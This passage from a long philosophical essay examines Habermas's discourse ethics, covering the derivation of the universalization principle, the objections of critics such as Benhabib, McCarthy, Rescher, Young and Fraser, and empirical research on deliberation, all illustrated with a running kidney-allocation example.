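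"Accept" needs interpretation when there aren't enough kidneys. Somebody dies under every rule, so every rule would fail if people could accept only rules that left them no worse off. It makes more sense to say that a patient can accept a rule when his objection to it is weaker than the objections others would have to each alternative. The man and woman seem to have proceeded this way, but comparing objections is an addition to (U), and people may disagree about which objection is weaker.

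### The derivation

So far (U) is a plausible proposal. Habermas wanted to show that people who argue about norms are committed to it whether or not they find it plausible. His argument has this form:

1. Anyone who argues in earnest accepts the rules of argument, which include open access, equal chances to speak, sincerity and freedom from coercion.
2. Anyone who argues about norms knows what it means to justify a norm.
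3. Therefore anyone who argues about norms accepts (U).

In 1983 Habermas derived (U) from Alexy's rules and what he called a weak idea of normative justification, and then inferred (D) from (U). In the later version he starts with (D), which expresses what it means to justify a norm, and ends with (U).

In the 1998 text, Habermas explained how the rules are supposed to lead to (U). He argued that since nobody with a relevant contribution is shut out and all have equal rights to speak, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests and values can influence the result. Since nobody deceives or coerces anyone, only reasons can decide it. And since all participants assume that the others are also seeking agreement, they can only accept a norm jointly. A norm that survives such a discussion would therefore satisfy (U).

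### The sceptic's contradiction

Habermas and Apel used the performative contradiction to show that people who argue accept these rules. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* defines it as an inconsistency between the content of a claim and something the speaker must presuppose for her act of claiming to be valid. The classic example is the British philosopher G. E. Moore's "It is raining but I don't believe it." The two parts can both be true, but by asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents herself as believing it.

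Suppose a moral sceptic, who thinks that nobody can justify any norm, tells the transplant committee that no kidney rule is right or wrong and that the rules of argument are local customs that bind nobody. He wants the committee to believe him because his reasons are good. If he had bribed the chairman, or locked out everyone with a counterargument, the committee's agreement would not support his view. He therefore relies on the same rules of argument that he says bind nobody.

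This is an effective reply to his remark about argument, but it does not address his claim that no kidney rule is right or wrong. He can defend that claim honestly, hear every objection and give everybody equal time without contradicting anything he presupposes. The performative contradiction at most supports the premise about the rules of argument. To refute scepticism about morality, Habermas still has to get from those rules to (U).

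### The sceptic who stays silent

The sceptic can also avoid contradicting himself by refusing to argue. Habermas replied in 1983 that someone who refuses to argue still takes part in everyday communication, and that withdrawing from it altogether would risk isolation, mental illness or even suicide.

This reply depends on facts about human beings and their societies, such as people's need for language. The necessity it establishes is therefore what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls weakly transcendental. People who live together by talking cannot avoid certain assumptions. Habermas added in 1998 that argument exists in all cultures, at least informally, and that no other practice could replace it.

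Habermas is probably right that hardly anyone can avoid arguing altogether, but it is much easier to refuse selectively. A surgeon may argue carefully with her colleagues about survival estimates, discuss her children's schooling with her husband, and tell patients that the kidney list is not up for discussion, all without risking isolation. Habermas can criticize her if she claims that the list is justified but refuses to justify it. If she makes no such claim and simply applies the list, nothing forces her to start arguing about it.

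### Duties in arguing and duties in acting

The surgeon's case raises the problem that the rules of argument govern how people behave once they are arguing, but do not oblige anyone to start or determine whom to argue with. The German philosopher Albrecht Wellmer, whose essays on ethics appeared in English in *The Persistence of Modernity* (1991), thought this problem decisive. He distinguished obligations of rationality, which concern arguments regardless of who makes them, from moral obligations, which concern people regardless of how good their arguments are.

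Suppose the committee listens to the man of 60 for a whole afternoon, answers all his points and puts no pressure on him. On Monday his clinic cancels his dialysis without telling him. The clinic has wronged him, but nobody broke a rule of argument then, since nobody was arguing. The clinic would have wronged him just as much if he had been too ill to argue at all.

Habermas largely accepts the distinction. In the 1998 text he writes that equal rights to speak and the duty to be truthful in a discourse are argumentative, not moral, and that freedom from coercion concerns the discussion, not people's relations outside it. Moral obligations attach only to the norms that people bring into a discourse and justify there. For example, the participants might justify a norm that forbids clinics from cancelling treatment without warning, and that norm would protect the man on Monday.

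This defends Habermas against the charge of circularity, because his premises contain no moral duties. But it makes the derivation harder to complete, since he must then explain why people who accept those premises must also accept a moral principle. That explanation depends on what "knowing what it means to justify a norm" includes.

### Benhabib's charge

If justifying a norm means only giving reasons that others can find convincing, that does not settle which reasons count. The members of a religious community might justify a kidney rule to one another from scripture, giving each member a fair hearing, and consider effects on individual interests irrelevant. They would still know what it is to justify a norm. If justifying a norm instead means showing that everyone could accept its effects on each person's interests, then (U) follows, but only because the premise already contains it.

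In the 1980s and early 1990s, the political philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued that the rules of argument are either too weak to yield a moral principle or so strong that they already contain one. She also thought (U) was redundant, because people who have (D) and fair rules of discussion can decide for themselves how important consequences are. In her view, a further principle about consequences only confuses matters.

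Benhabib would keep (D) and state its moral assumptions openly. One is universal respect, the recognition that every being capable of speech and action has a right to take part in the moral conversation. Another is egalitarian reciprocity, which gives each participant the same rights to speak, raise topics and question the terms of the discussion. She called this a "weak justification programme", because an analysis of speech will not force someone who rejects equal respect to accept it. Habermas wanted his derivation to defeat the sceptic on grounds that even a sceptic must accept. Benhabib's approach is more candid, but the sceptic can simply reject her assumptions.

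Habermas has a reasonable answer to the charge of redundancy. His later (D) covers legal and other norms as well as moral ones, and does not specify what kind of argument is needed. (U) supplies a rule of argument for moral questions, which differ from the questions a legislature faces. Matthias Kettner, another critic discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, thinks this answer gives up too much, because a (D) neutral between morality and law cannot provide the moral grounding that the original project promised. He therefore speaks of that project's "disappearance".

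### The missing premises

The argument needs a further premise to get from an equal chance to speak to equal weight for everyone's interests. Suppose everyone has the same chance to speak, and a doctor argues that a year of life at 30 matters more than a year at 60 because a younger person has more unfinished plans. A man of 60 thinks it over and sincerely agrees. Nobody excluded, deceived or threatened him, but the reason that convinced him does not give equal weight to his remaining years. Habermas could reply that if the man really agrees, a rule based on this reason does treat him as an equal, or that he has missed a better argument. Both replies rely on a view of what equal treatment requires, which the rules for speaking do not supply.

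(U) also refers to consequences and interests, which do not appear in the rules of argument. William Rehg, an American philosopher who tried to complete the derivation, added an assumption about the circumstances in which people turn to discourse. This is sensible, because if people argue about norms when their interests conflict and they need a common rule, they will naturally examine how each proposed rule would affect those interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats Rehg as the one possible exception to the general view, shared by Habermas's followers and critics, that the logical derivation fails, but even his version needs this assumption in addition to the fact that someone is arguing.

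Habermas originally treated practical discourse as a continuation of the claims to rightness that people make in everyday speech, so the defence of (U) could start from an analysis of speech acts. In *Rebooting Discourse Ethics* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that Habermas's later revisions cut the connection between discourse and everyday speech, and so removed the basis of the argument. Someone who accepts the later theory would need an independent reason to think that ordinary speakers are committed to moral discourse at all.

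In *Modernity and morality in Habermas's discourse ethics* (2000), James Gordon Finlayson argues that Habermas's proposed derivation of the moral principle (U) from non-moral premises is impossible, not merely unfinished. He thinks (U) is better understood as an inference to the best explanation, based on how modern people argue about morality. That inference requires premises from Habermas's theory of modernization, his account of how societies lose a shared religious or traditional basis for their norms.

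In *What Goes Wrong in Habermas's Pragmatic Justification of (U)?*, Ndayambaje (2017) argued that the presuppositions of argument have a "fiduciary" status, meaning roughly that people take them on trust, and that Habermas does not distinguish perspectival from comprehensive universalization. Without that distinction, a doctor who honestly expects any reasonable person to agree with her about a rule might seem to have shown that it is acceptable from everyone's point of view, when she has only extended her own.

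### Apel's ultimate grounding

Apel thought the performative contradiction could achieve much more than Habermas allowed. In his chapter of *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr, eds., 1990), he claims that the basic form of this ethics can be grounded "in an undisputably valid manner", without predictions about history or a picture of a better world. He called this *Letztbegründung*, or ultimate justification.

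Apel considered a presupposition ultimate if nobody can dispute it without a performative contradiction and nobody can prove it without already assuming it. He took the lack of a non-circular proof, which would normally count against a principle, as a sign that the principle is a condition of proving anything. He did not think the silent sceptic was a problem, because a person who seriously wonders whether ethics has a foundation is already arguing, at least with himself, and someone who never wonders has raised no objection.

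According to the philosopher Christoph Lumer, Habermas attempted the same kind of justification in the original manuscript of his 1983 book and then gave it up. In the published version, looking for performative contradictions helps identify the rules of argument but does not justify them, and a philosopher who uses this test can still get the rules wrong.

Apel answered that this caution could not extend to everything. A person who says that any claim may turn out to be false assumes that arguments can reveal mistakes, so she cannot treat that assumption as one more hypothesis. He seems right about this, but the assumption commits her to very little. The sceptic at the committee meeting could accept it and still ask why he should care about older patients' interests when he decides how to act. Apel needed the undeniable presuppositions to include equal respect for every possible partner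 in argument, and Wellmer's distinction between arguments and persons applies to him even more directly than to Habermas.

### Habermas's weaker claim

By 1998 Habermas was describing (U) as a proposal that people reach by abduction, inferring a hypothesis from what it would explain. He imagined members of a modern society who still argue about right and wrong but no longer share a religion or a way of life that could settle their disputes. They reject violence and do not want a mere compromise. They try to agree on a common idea of the good life, and fail. They now share only the practice of deliberating together, so they look there for an impartial standard.

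(D) expresses that standard, and (U) is the rule they try out when they apply it. They may be satisfied with (U) as long as it proves useful and doesn't lead to results that seem plainly wrong. Habermas still thought that a philosopher had to go further and derive (U) from (D) and the presuppositions of argument. But he now wrote that such considerations could only make (U) plausible, and that even this required additional support from the theory of modernization.

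Habermas wanted to derive (U) from universal features of argument to remove the suspicion that it reflects European prejudices. His appeal to modernization raises that suspicion again. Amy Allen, an American critical theorist, argues that his account of modernization as a learning process ranks European modernity above other ways of life. If she is right, he cannot use that account to show that (U) is culturally neutral.

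Habermas's imagined story fits the kidney dispute fairly well. The patients on an American transplant list share no faith or tradition that decides between the young and the old, and most of them want a rule they can defend to one another, so they have a good reason to try (U). A community that still settles such questions by a tradition its members accept would need a different reason, which the weaker argument does not provide.

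## Would free discussion end in agreement?

If the people on the American transplant list did adopt (U) and argued about the kidneys under fair conditions, with everyone present and no deadline, they might still disagree. Some critics think this possibility refutes discourse ethics, and some defenders answer that Habermas never promised agreement. Who is right depends on what he claimed. People confuse at least four claims about agreement, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

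### Four claims about agreement

The aim claim is that people who argue about a norm are trying to reach agreement. A doctor who gives patients her reasons for the life-years rule wants them to accept it because of those reasons. The evidence claim is that agreement after a fair discussion is a sign that the norm is valid, much as a clean audit is a sign of honest accounts. The stronger constitutive claim is that a norm's validity consists in everyone being able to agree to it under ideal conditions, so the kidney rule has no other standard to meet. The prediction claim is that an ideal discussion would in fact end in agreement.

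People can aim at an agreement that is impossible to reach, so their aiming at agreement does not imply the prediction that they would reach it. The constitutive claim does not imply the prediction either. If even an ideal discussion about kidneys would never end in agreement, someone who holds the constitutive claim should conclude that no kidney rule is valid. A transplant authority would find that conclusion unwelcome, but it is not a contradiction. The constitutive claim implies the prediction only with the added premise that every moral question has a right answer.

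| Claim | Did Habermas hold it? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Yes, throughout | People who argue in earnest without seeking agreement |
| Evidence | Yes, as a fallible sign | Groups that agree just as readily on opposite conclusions |
| Constitutive | For truth and rightness in 1973, later for rightness alone | A norm that is right although ideal participants would reject it |
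| Prediction | Not as a forecast | Fair and well-informed people who go on disagreeing |

Habermas secured the claim that discourse aims at consensus partly by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts speech as discourse only if it is explicitly oriented towards a rationally motivated consensus. A meeting at which patients simply tell their stories therefore doesn't count as discourse, even a failed one. As with his claim about people who argue "in earnest", the definition rules out counterexamples but makes the claim less informative.

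His position on the prediction claim is less clear. In 1983 he introduced (U) as a rule that makes agreement in practical discourses possible, which is a much weaker claim than that agreement will come. Yet he also thought that participants must assume there is a right answer to find, and the constitutive claim commits him to predicting that if a kidney rule is valid, people arguing under ideal conditions could all come to accept it.

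### Truth and rightness

Habermas kept the constitutive claim for norms but gave it up in stages for facts. In the essay published in English in 1998, he still explained truth through justification, but he distinguished a statement that is "justified in our context" from one that is "justified in every context". In his view, anyone who asserts something is obliged to defend it against all future objections, including those nobody has thought of. In *Truth and Justification*, a collection published in German in 1999, he stopped explaining truth through justification and held that it depends on a world that is the same for everyone and exists independently of what anyone can justify.

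The collection's essay "Rightness versus Truth" contrasts truth with moral rightness. Strydom (2018), in *On Habermas's differentiation of rightness from truth*, calls rightness "justification-immanent" and truth "justification-transcendent". Real agreement on a kidney rule can still be mistaken, because real discussions leave people out and overlook side effects. But the rule is then mistaken because people in a better discussion would not have agreed to it, whereas a claim about survival is mistaken when the statisticians' model doesn't match what happens in the patients' bodies.

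This difference makes the prediction claim harder to believe in morals than in science. Researchers who disagree about graft survival have some reason to expect to converge, since whether the kidneys fail does not depend on anyone's theory. Nothing comparable pushes people toward agreement about whether waiting time should count. Habermas answers in "Rightness versus Truth" that objections from other people play this role in morals. If a rule neglects somebody, that person will object, and the objection counts against the rule the way a failed prediction counts against a scientific theory.

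That idea replaces one source of resistance with many. Failed predictions all come from the same world, but objections come from people who want different things, so removing one patient's objection to the kidney rule may create another's. The pressure to revise the rule is constant, but it need not push in a single direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Habermas for calling rightness analogous to truth without explaining the basis of the analogy. He did name one common feature, that people test both kinds of claim by exchanging reasons. But sharing a method of testing does not show that the method leads to a single result in both cases, which the prediction of agreement requires.

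### Interests that everyone can share

Habermas made his theory easier to defend by limiting what people have to agree about. The consensus claim covers only moral norms, which express generalizable interests, or interests that everyone affected can recognise as shared. For example, nobody on a transplant list wants doctors to be able to sell places on it, so a ban on such sales would express an interest they all have.

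Other conflicts involve no such common interest. Suppose two hospitals each want the region's only tissue-typing laboratory. They can argue about costs and travel times, but only one will get it, and there may be no argument that would convince the other that it should have wanted this outcome. Habermas would let them bargain, so one hospital might take the laboratory and the other the training programme for surgeons. In *Between Facts and Norms* he wrote that a consensus rests on reasons that convince all parties in the same way, while the parties to a compromise can each accept it for their own reasons.

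Habermas thought a fair compromise has to leave everyone better off than no arrangement would, keep out free riders who take the benefits without contributing, and protect parties from giving up more than they gain. The parties must also be able to justify the rules of bargaining to one another. So the hospitals still need discourse about what a fair negotiation would be before they negotiate.

Bargaining can also hide a shared interest. In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas wrote of "suppressed generalizable interests", which people would recognise if they could discuss them freely. If the two hospitals settle their quarrel by passing the cost of the laboratory on to dialysis patients who have no part in the negotiations, they have bargained over something that called for a discourse with the patients.

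Disagreements about ways of life belong to the ethical discourses described earlier, in which two countries may reach different answers without either being mistaken. Lawmaking mixes all these kinds of reasons with compromises, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls consensus there "a messy and imperfect affair".

With these limits, the theory requires agreement on far fewer things than its critics often suppose. But the limits also mean that a failure to agree is never clear evidence against the theory. If the man of 60 and the woman of 35 never agree about years of life, a defender of Habermas can say that they have not talked long enough, or that the interest at stake was not generalizable. Only the discussion itself could show which explanation is correct, so people in the middle of a dispute cannot know whether to keep arguing or start bargaining.

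### McCarthy's objection

The American philosopher Thomas McCarthy, who translated *The Theory of Communicative Action* into English, doubted that people could sort their disputes in this way. In *Legitimacy and Diversity*, his essay for a 1996 symposium on *Between Facts and Norms*, he observes that Habermas had always accommodated conflicts of interest more readily than conflicts of values and worldviews. This left, in McCarthy's phrase, "agreement at the center and disagreement in the margins".

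McCarthy's difficulty is that people work out what their interests are by drawing on ideas about what makes a life go well. Whether ten more years of life at 60 are worth as much as ten more at 35, for example, depends on what one thinks old age is for. Patients who disagree about that will also disagree about which rule is equally good for everyone, even after hearing each other out.

They may also disagree about whether a question is moral or ethical. Surgeons take many donor kidneys from people whose brains have permanently stopped working while a machine keeps oxygen flowing to their organs. Most doctors consider such people dead, but some religious believers consider them alive, so they see removing the organs as killing and the question as plainly moral. A secular neighbour may see the question as ethical, treating the belief as part of a religious way of life that deserves respect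 in the believer's own case. They cannot settle their dispute by assigning it to the right kind of discourse, because they disagree about which kind is right.

McCarthy concluded that "the consent of the governed" has less to do with knowledge than Habermas thought. Citizens often go along with a law they consider wrong because the procedure was fair and they want to go on living with the people who outvoted them. Such acceptance falls between a bargain and a rational consensus, because these citizens are not simply pursuing their own advantage, but nobody has convinced them either.

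Habermas answered McCarthy and other critics in *Reply to Symposium Participants* (1996). He kept the assumption that there is a right answer. Without it, he argued, people would have no reason to try to convince one another, and political argument would decline into a strategic struggle for power. In his view, a majority decision interrupts a discussion for practical reasons. The minority can accept it provisionally without believing that the majority was right, because they keep the right to reopen the question.

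Habermas also proposed that people who cannot separate a dispute from their ways of life should move to a more abstract question and ask what arrangement would let them live side by side with equal rights. He had tried this approach on abortion in *Justification and Application*. A 1991 New Jersey law does something like this for brain death. It bars doctors from declaring a patient dead on brain criteria alone if doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. Believers and unbelievers can both accept the exemption without agreeing on when a person dies.

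The law protects believers from having the neighbour's definition applied to their own families, but it does not help a believer who thinks that surgeons are killing other people's relatives. He would say that an exemption is not an adequate response to killing, and that offering him one already treats his view as a matter of religious identity. Moving to a more abstract question works when all parties are willing to see their convictions as one way of life among several, and McCarthy's objection concerns people who are not.

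Habermas accepted that the boundary was not perfectly sharp, since people can discuss many questions both ethically and morally. He also wrote of a "remnant of the good at the core of the right", which he saw as a feature of morality that did not threaten his distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rainer Forst is one of the few defenders of the distinction, while Kettner thinks Habermas drew it by "terminological fiat". McCarthy's problem also applies to the procedures that Habermas's answer relies on. Habermas's later paper *On Law and Disagreement* discusses the argument of the legal theorists Frank Michelman and Jeremy Waldron that constitutional principles have no stable meaning apart from their application. If they are right, an outvoted minority may dispute whether the vote itself was fair, and its members cannot appeal to a background agreement on what fairness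 requires.

### Rescher on living without consensus

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher went further than McCarthy and denied that rational people should expect to agree at all. In *Pluralism: Against the Demand for Consensus*, he starts from the fact that what it is rational to believe depends on the evidence one has, and different lives supply different evidence. Suppose a paediatric surgeon has watched teenagers die, and a dialysis nurse has spent twenty years with people in their sixties who were told to be patient. They will learn something by telling each other about their experience, but neither can convey all of it in an afternoon. They may then weigh the same considerations differently without either being careless or biased.

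Rescher was not a relativist. The surgeon may hold her view firmly, think the nurse is mistaken and give her reasons. She only has to accept that the nurse could remain unpersuaded without being irrational.

Habermas could defend the prediction claim by answering that an ideal discussion has no time limit, so the surgeon and the nurse could go on exchanging experiences until the difference between them disappeared. But the longer the discussion has to last, the less its participants resemble the people whose disagreement it was supposed to settle. After enough idealization, they would have shared everything that made their judgements differ, and their agreement would hardly be surprising.

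Rescher also attacked the claim that communication aims at agreement. In the chapter *Does Communication Require Consensus?* he argues that people can communicate without sharing beliefs, values or even a conception of the thing they are talking about. They need to presume that they are talking about the same thing and that the other person intends to communicate. The nurse and the surgeon can discuss Mr Smith's operation even if they have quite different ideas of a "good outcome". This seems right about communication in general, but it is less damaging to Habermas's narrower claim about people who dispute a norm and try to justify it to each other. When the surgeon defends her rule to the nurse, she does seem to want his agreement, whether or not she expects to get it.

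Rescher holds that cooperation requires only acquiescence. In *Is Consensus Required for a Benign Social Order?* he considers how people can limit conflict without resolving it, for instance by submitting to binding arbitration. The surgeon can work under a waiting-time rule she thinks is wrong, as long as she can live with it and prefers it to the collapse of the transplant programme.

This is a more realistic account of how hospitals keep running than anything in discourse ethics. But what people can live with depends on their alternatives. A man with five years to live on dialysis and nowhere else to go will acquiesce in almost any allocation rule, including one that puts him last because of his age. His acquiescence shows that the programme is stable, but it is very little evidence that the programme treats him justly. Habermas asks whether a norm deserves to be accepted, and Rescher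 shows that people can cooperate without answering that question. Someone could consistently accept both Rescher's view of cooperation and Habermas's view of moral validity if she was prepared to find that very few norms are valid.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

There is room for partial agreement between convincing everybody and merely getting them to put up with a decision. The political scientists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) call this meta-consensus in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*. They accept, and even value, disagreement about values, beliefs and preferences, but argue that people can agree at a higher level about each.

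In normative meta-consensus, people accept the other side's values as legitimate. The surgeon accepts that fairness to those who have waited is a legitimate concern, and the nurse accepts that saving years of life is one too, although they still rank the two differently. Epistemic meta-consensus concerns beliefs. Two statisticians may trust different survival models while each regards the other's as credible. In preference meta-consensus, people agree on which options are worth considering and how those options relate to one another, but not on which to choose. *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007), by the same authors, proposes meta-consensus as an ideal outcome for deliberation. Earlier theorists had said much more about ideal procedures than about what those procedures should produce.

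A meta-consensus can also make decisions worse. Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that we need to examine its content and the conditions under which people reached it. For example, a committee could agree that only medical considerations are legitimate because no patients were there to mention anything else.

### A majority cycle and how to escape it

A small vote shows the value of agreeing on how options relate. A surgeon, a nurse and a patient have to choose between three rules for allocating kidneys. Rule A uses life years, rule B uses a score that combines life years with waiting time, and rule C uses waiting time alone. The patient likes C best, but he prefers A to B because he can follow A and distrusts a score he cannot see the workings of.

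| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Nurse | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Patient | C, A, B | C, B, A |

Before the discussion, the surgeon and the patient prefer A to B, the surgeon and the nurse prefer B to C, and the nurse and the patient prefer C to A. Each rule loses to another by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it gives whoever sets the order of voting a lot of power. If the chair puts A against B first and the winner against C, C wins. If she starts with B against C, A wins. If she starts with C against A, B wins.

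Now suppose someone explains the combined score to the patient. He comes to see the rules as lying on a line from A through B to C, with each step giving more weight to waiting time. He still wants C most, but he now sees B as a step towards it, so he ranks A last. The nurse and the patient prefer B to A, and the surgeon and the nurse still prefer B to C. B therefore beats both A and C, whatever order the chair chooses for the votes, although all three people still have different first choices.

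A person's ranking is single-peaked on a line if they have a favourite point and like options less the further they lie from it in either direction. In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black showed that if everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same line and the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. The political philosopher Christian List concludes that unanimity is sufficient but not necessary to avoid Condorcet's paradox.

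The surgeon still thinks that A is right and has lost a vote, so B's victory is not a rational consensus and does not show that B passes (U). B also won partly because it was in the middle of the line. Had the committee put a lottery on the list, or described the options by cost, the line might have looked different and another rule might have ended up in the middle. The vote would come out the same even if the three people understood the line differently. The surgeon may think it runs from good medicine to sentiment, and the patient may think it runs from favouring the young to treating people equally.

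### What happens when people deliberate

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested the idea in *Deliberation, single-peakedness, and the possibility of meaningful democracy*, using data from Deliberative Polls. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together, usually for a weekend. The participants discuss the issue in moderated small groups, question experts, and then answer the same survey again.

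A group's closeness to single-peakedness is measured by the largest share of its members that any one line fits. In the kidney example, no line fits all three people before the discussion, but several fit two, so the score is 2/3. After the discussion it is 3/3. In the polls, List and colleagues found that scores rose after deliberation, and rose more on issues that had attracted little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on the best option did not generally increase, so the rise in scores was not a by-product of it.

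This evidence supports the idea that discussion can produce meta-consensus, but counts somewhat against the expectation that it will produce unanimity. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of discussion from that of the briefing material. The weaker effect on well-known issues also suggests that deliberation structures people's views best when they have not yet formed many, so it may do less for transplant patients, who have usually thought about the kidney rule for years. In computer simulations, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found that discussion could even create cycles when the simulated participants gave very heavy weight to their own opinions.

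Research on group polarization gives more cause for worry. A group polarizes, in this sense, when discussion moves it towards a more extreme version of the view it already leaned to. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Each of the ten groups, most of which had six members, came from a single city. They discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and members recorded their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of the same group disagreed less with one another afterwards, and the two cities' views moved further apart.

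The usual explanation is that like-minded people mostly hear arguments for what they already think, and want to look good to the others in the room. The Colorado groups were far from an ideal speech situation, since the organisers had deliberately kept the other side out. The experiment therefore does not refute any claim about ideal discussion, but it does count against a careless version of the evidence claim. People in both cities came to agree more with those around them, but the two cities moved in opposite directions on each issue, so growing agreement cannot by itself have been a sign that they were nearing the right answer.

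Mixed groups with moderators behave differently. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 2,601 pairs of a small group and an issue from 21 Deliberative Polls. They found no routine or strong polarization, only a faint tendency towards moderation. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, used a control group. More than 500 American voters discussed five national issues over a long weekend, and Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on policy and came to dislike each other less. Moving closer together does not amount to agreement, however, and few committees can provide a weekend of discussion with a trained moderator.

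Together, the studies suggest that who is in a group matters at least as much as its members' exchange of reasons. If ten panels of kidney patients all endorsed the life-years rule, the authority would first have to ask how old the patients were and how they had been divided into panels.

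## Who is heard: objections from theorists of difference

Suppose the transplant authority gets the composition of its panel right. Half the members are over 60, several are on dialysis, and everyone may speak for as long as anyone else. The older patients might still have little effect on the result, according to critics known as theorists of difference, who argue that supposedly neutral rules of discussion favour the speech and standpoint of dominant groups. These critics disagree about the remedy, but they share an argument that runs roughly like this:

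1. The rules give all speakers the same rights and ask them to persuade one another by argument alone.
2. Listeners tend to recognise speech as argument when it is calm, general and formally ordered, with premises that lead to a conclusion.
3. People learn to speak like this at universities and in the professions, so some groups get far more practice than others.
4. Listeners also give more credit to speakers of high standing, even when others make the same point.
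5. A discussion with equal rights can therefore leave the dominant groups in charge, and its result will look impartial because nobody broke a rule.

Scudder (2015) finds the core of this argument in the work of two American political theorists, Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders. Both held that a discussion open only to rational argument favours those already in power. The claims about practice and credit are empirical, and researchers have tested them on juries and experimental groups. The claim about what counts as argument is harder to test, because it is partly a dispute about what theorists like Habermas mean by "argument".

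### Young on internal exclusion

In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young distinguished external from internal exclusion. Chambers (2007) explains in *Public Reason that Speaks to People* that external exclusion keeps people out of the room, whereas internal exclusion affects people in it, when unstated expectations about proper speech devalue what they say. Habermas's access rule addresses only external exclusion. Suppose a woman of 62 tells the panel, in tears, that after each dialysis session she sleeps for the rest of the day. The chair thanks her and turns to the statistician for "the evidence", so her contribution drops out of the discussion even though nobody has silenced her.

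Young had made a similar case in her 1996 essay "Communication and the Other", where she wrote that restricting democratic discussion to critical argument "tends to silence or devalue some people or groups". A passage quoted in *Elements of communicative democracy*, a set of course notes from Internet: Knowledge and Community, shows that she wanted greeting, rhetoric and narrative to supplement argument, not replace it.

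Greeting means publicly acknowledging the people one hopes to persuade. Chambers admits that she first wondered what greeting had to do with the serious business of democracy. Young answered that reasons have little effect on people who feel that the speaker is not addressing them. A surgeon who begins by acknowledging what the older patients will lose under the rule has not yet given them a reason to accept it, but they are more likely to listen to the reason that follows.

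Chambers sets out three arguments Young made in defense of rhetoric. First, speakers who claim to be dispassionate often disguise an interest as neutrality. Second, attempts to separate neutral speech from rhetoric have mostly disqualified people with little power. Third, a speaker who chooses words and images for a particular audience has to pay attention to what that audience needs. Chambers thinks the third argument has influenced theorists most, because it makes rhetoric useful to everyone in the discussion and not merely a concession to some of them.

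Narrative is the most useful for supplying missing information. *Storytelling*, from Internet: Knowledge and Community, lists what Young thought stories could convey: the experiences of people in a particular social position, the sources of their values, and how society as a whole looks from that position. The woman on dialysis can tell the surgeons what her days are like, which they could not easily learn from a survival curve. She may also know which clinics treat patients as a nuisance, and how the rule looks to somebody who cleans offices at night.

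Some of Young's opponents thought that such contributions would break public discussion into the complaints of separate groups. The political theorist Jean Bethke Elshtain, for example, wanted citizens to set aside their differences and look for a common good. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of the 2000 book, Young replied that appeals to a common good often favour dominant groups, whose own claims do not look like special interests. She also denied that a social group needs a shared identity. Its members stand in similar relations to other people and to institutions, but they may disagree about almost everything. Older kidney patients, for instance, vote for different parties and want different things from life, but under the life-years rule they all fall behind younger candidates. Young wanted people in such a position to explain how a rule looks from there so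 that everyone could judge it better.

This account partly conflicts with what Young wrote in 1996, when she described women's speech as more tentative and conciliatory and men's as more assertive. If groups have no essential attributes, a moderator cannot assume that a woman wants to tell a story or that a man wants to argue. The later view suggests that it is safer to let all speakers choose their form of speech and to check whether listeners take each form seriously.

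### Fraser's counterpublics

Young wanted to change how people speak in a common discussion, but the American philosopher Nancy Fraser doubted that a single common discussion was desirable in an unequal society. Her 1992 essay "Rethinking the Public Sphere" criticised Habermas's first major book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the book described how newspapers, coffee shops and public meetings in 18th- and 19th-century Europe gave rise to new norms of debate that partly embodied equality.

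Participants in that public sphere were supposed to set aside differences of rank and talk as if they were equals. Fraser replied that women and workers were largely absent, and that differences of status still have effects when people agree to ignore them. A doctor and her patient can agree to use first names at the panel, but he still remembers that she decides his treatment, and the agreement makes it seem impolite to mention this. Fraser thought it was usually better to discuss such inequalities openly.

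She also argued that subordinate groups need discussions of their own, which she called "subaltern counterpublics". Her example was American feminism, which had its own journals, bookshops and conferences. Women there developed terms such as "sexual harassment" for experiences that had been treated as private problems. These terms let them make claims in the wider public that others could understand and dispute. A dialysis patients' association might do the same by meeting without doctors. One member might say that he feels useless after treatment, others might recognise the feeling, and together they could develop an objection to the way the formula counts years.

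A patients' meeting might become as one-sided as the like-minded groups in Colorado, which moved further apart from each other. Fraser answers that counterpublics also prepare people to address outsiders, so their members will have to defend their views later. That is reasonable if the wider discussion takes place, but if the association meets for years and the authority never replies, its members have no opportunity to find out where they are wrong. Habermas came to accept much of the criticism from theorists of difference. In *Between Facts and Norms* he described a network of overlapping publics and argued that women themselves must help decide which differences between the sexes matter for equal treatment.

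### Benhabib's concrete other

Seyla Benhabib, who disputed Habermas's derivation of (U), made a related criticism as a supporter of discourse ethics. Her 1980s essay "The Generalized and the Concrete Other" discusses a dispute between the psychologists Lawrence Kohlberg and Carol Gilligan. Kohlberg had ranked people's moral development by how well they reasoned about rights and justice. Gilligan objected that his scale undervalued concern for care and relationships, which she had heard more often from women.

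Benhabib distinguished two ways of regarding another person. From the standpoint of the generalized other, I see someone with the same rights and duties as everyone else and disregard what makes her different. From the standpoint of the concrete other, I see an individual with a particular history, needs and attachments. Moral theorists had concentrated on the generalized other and had relegated both women and the concerns of the concrete other to private life.

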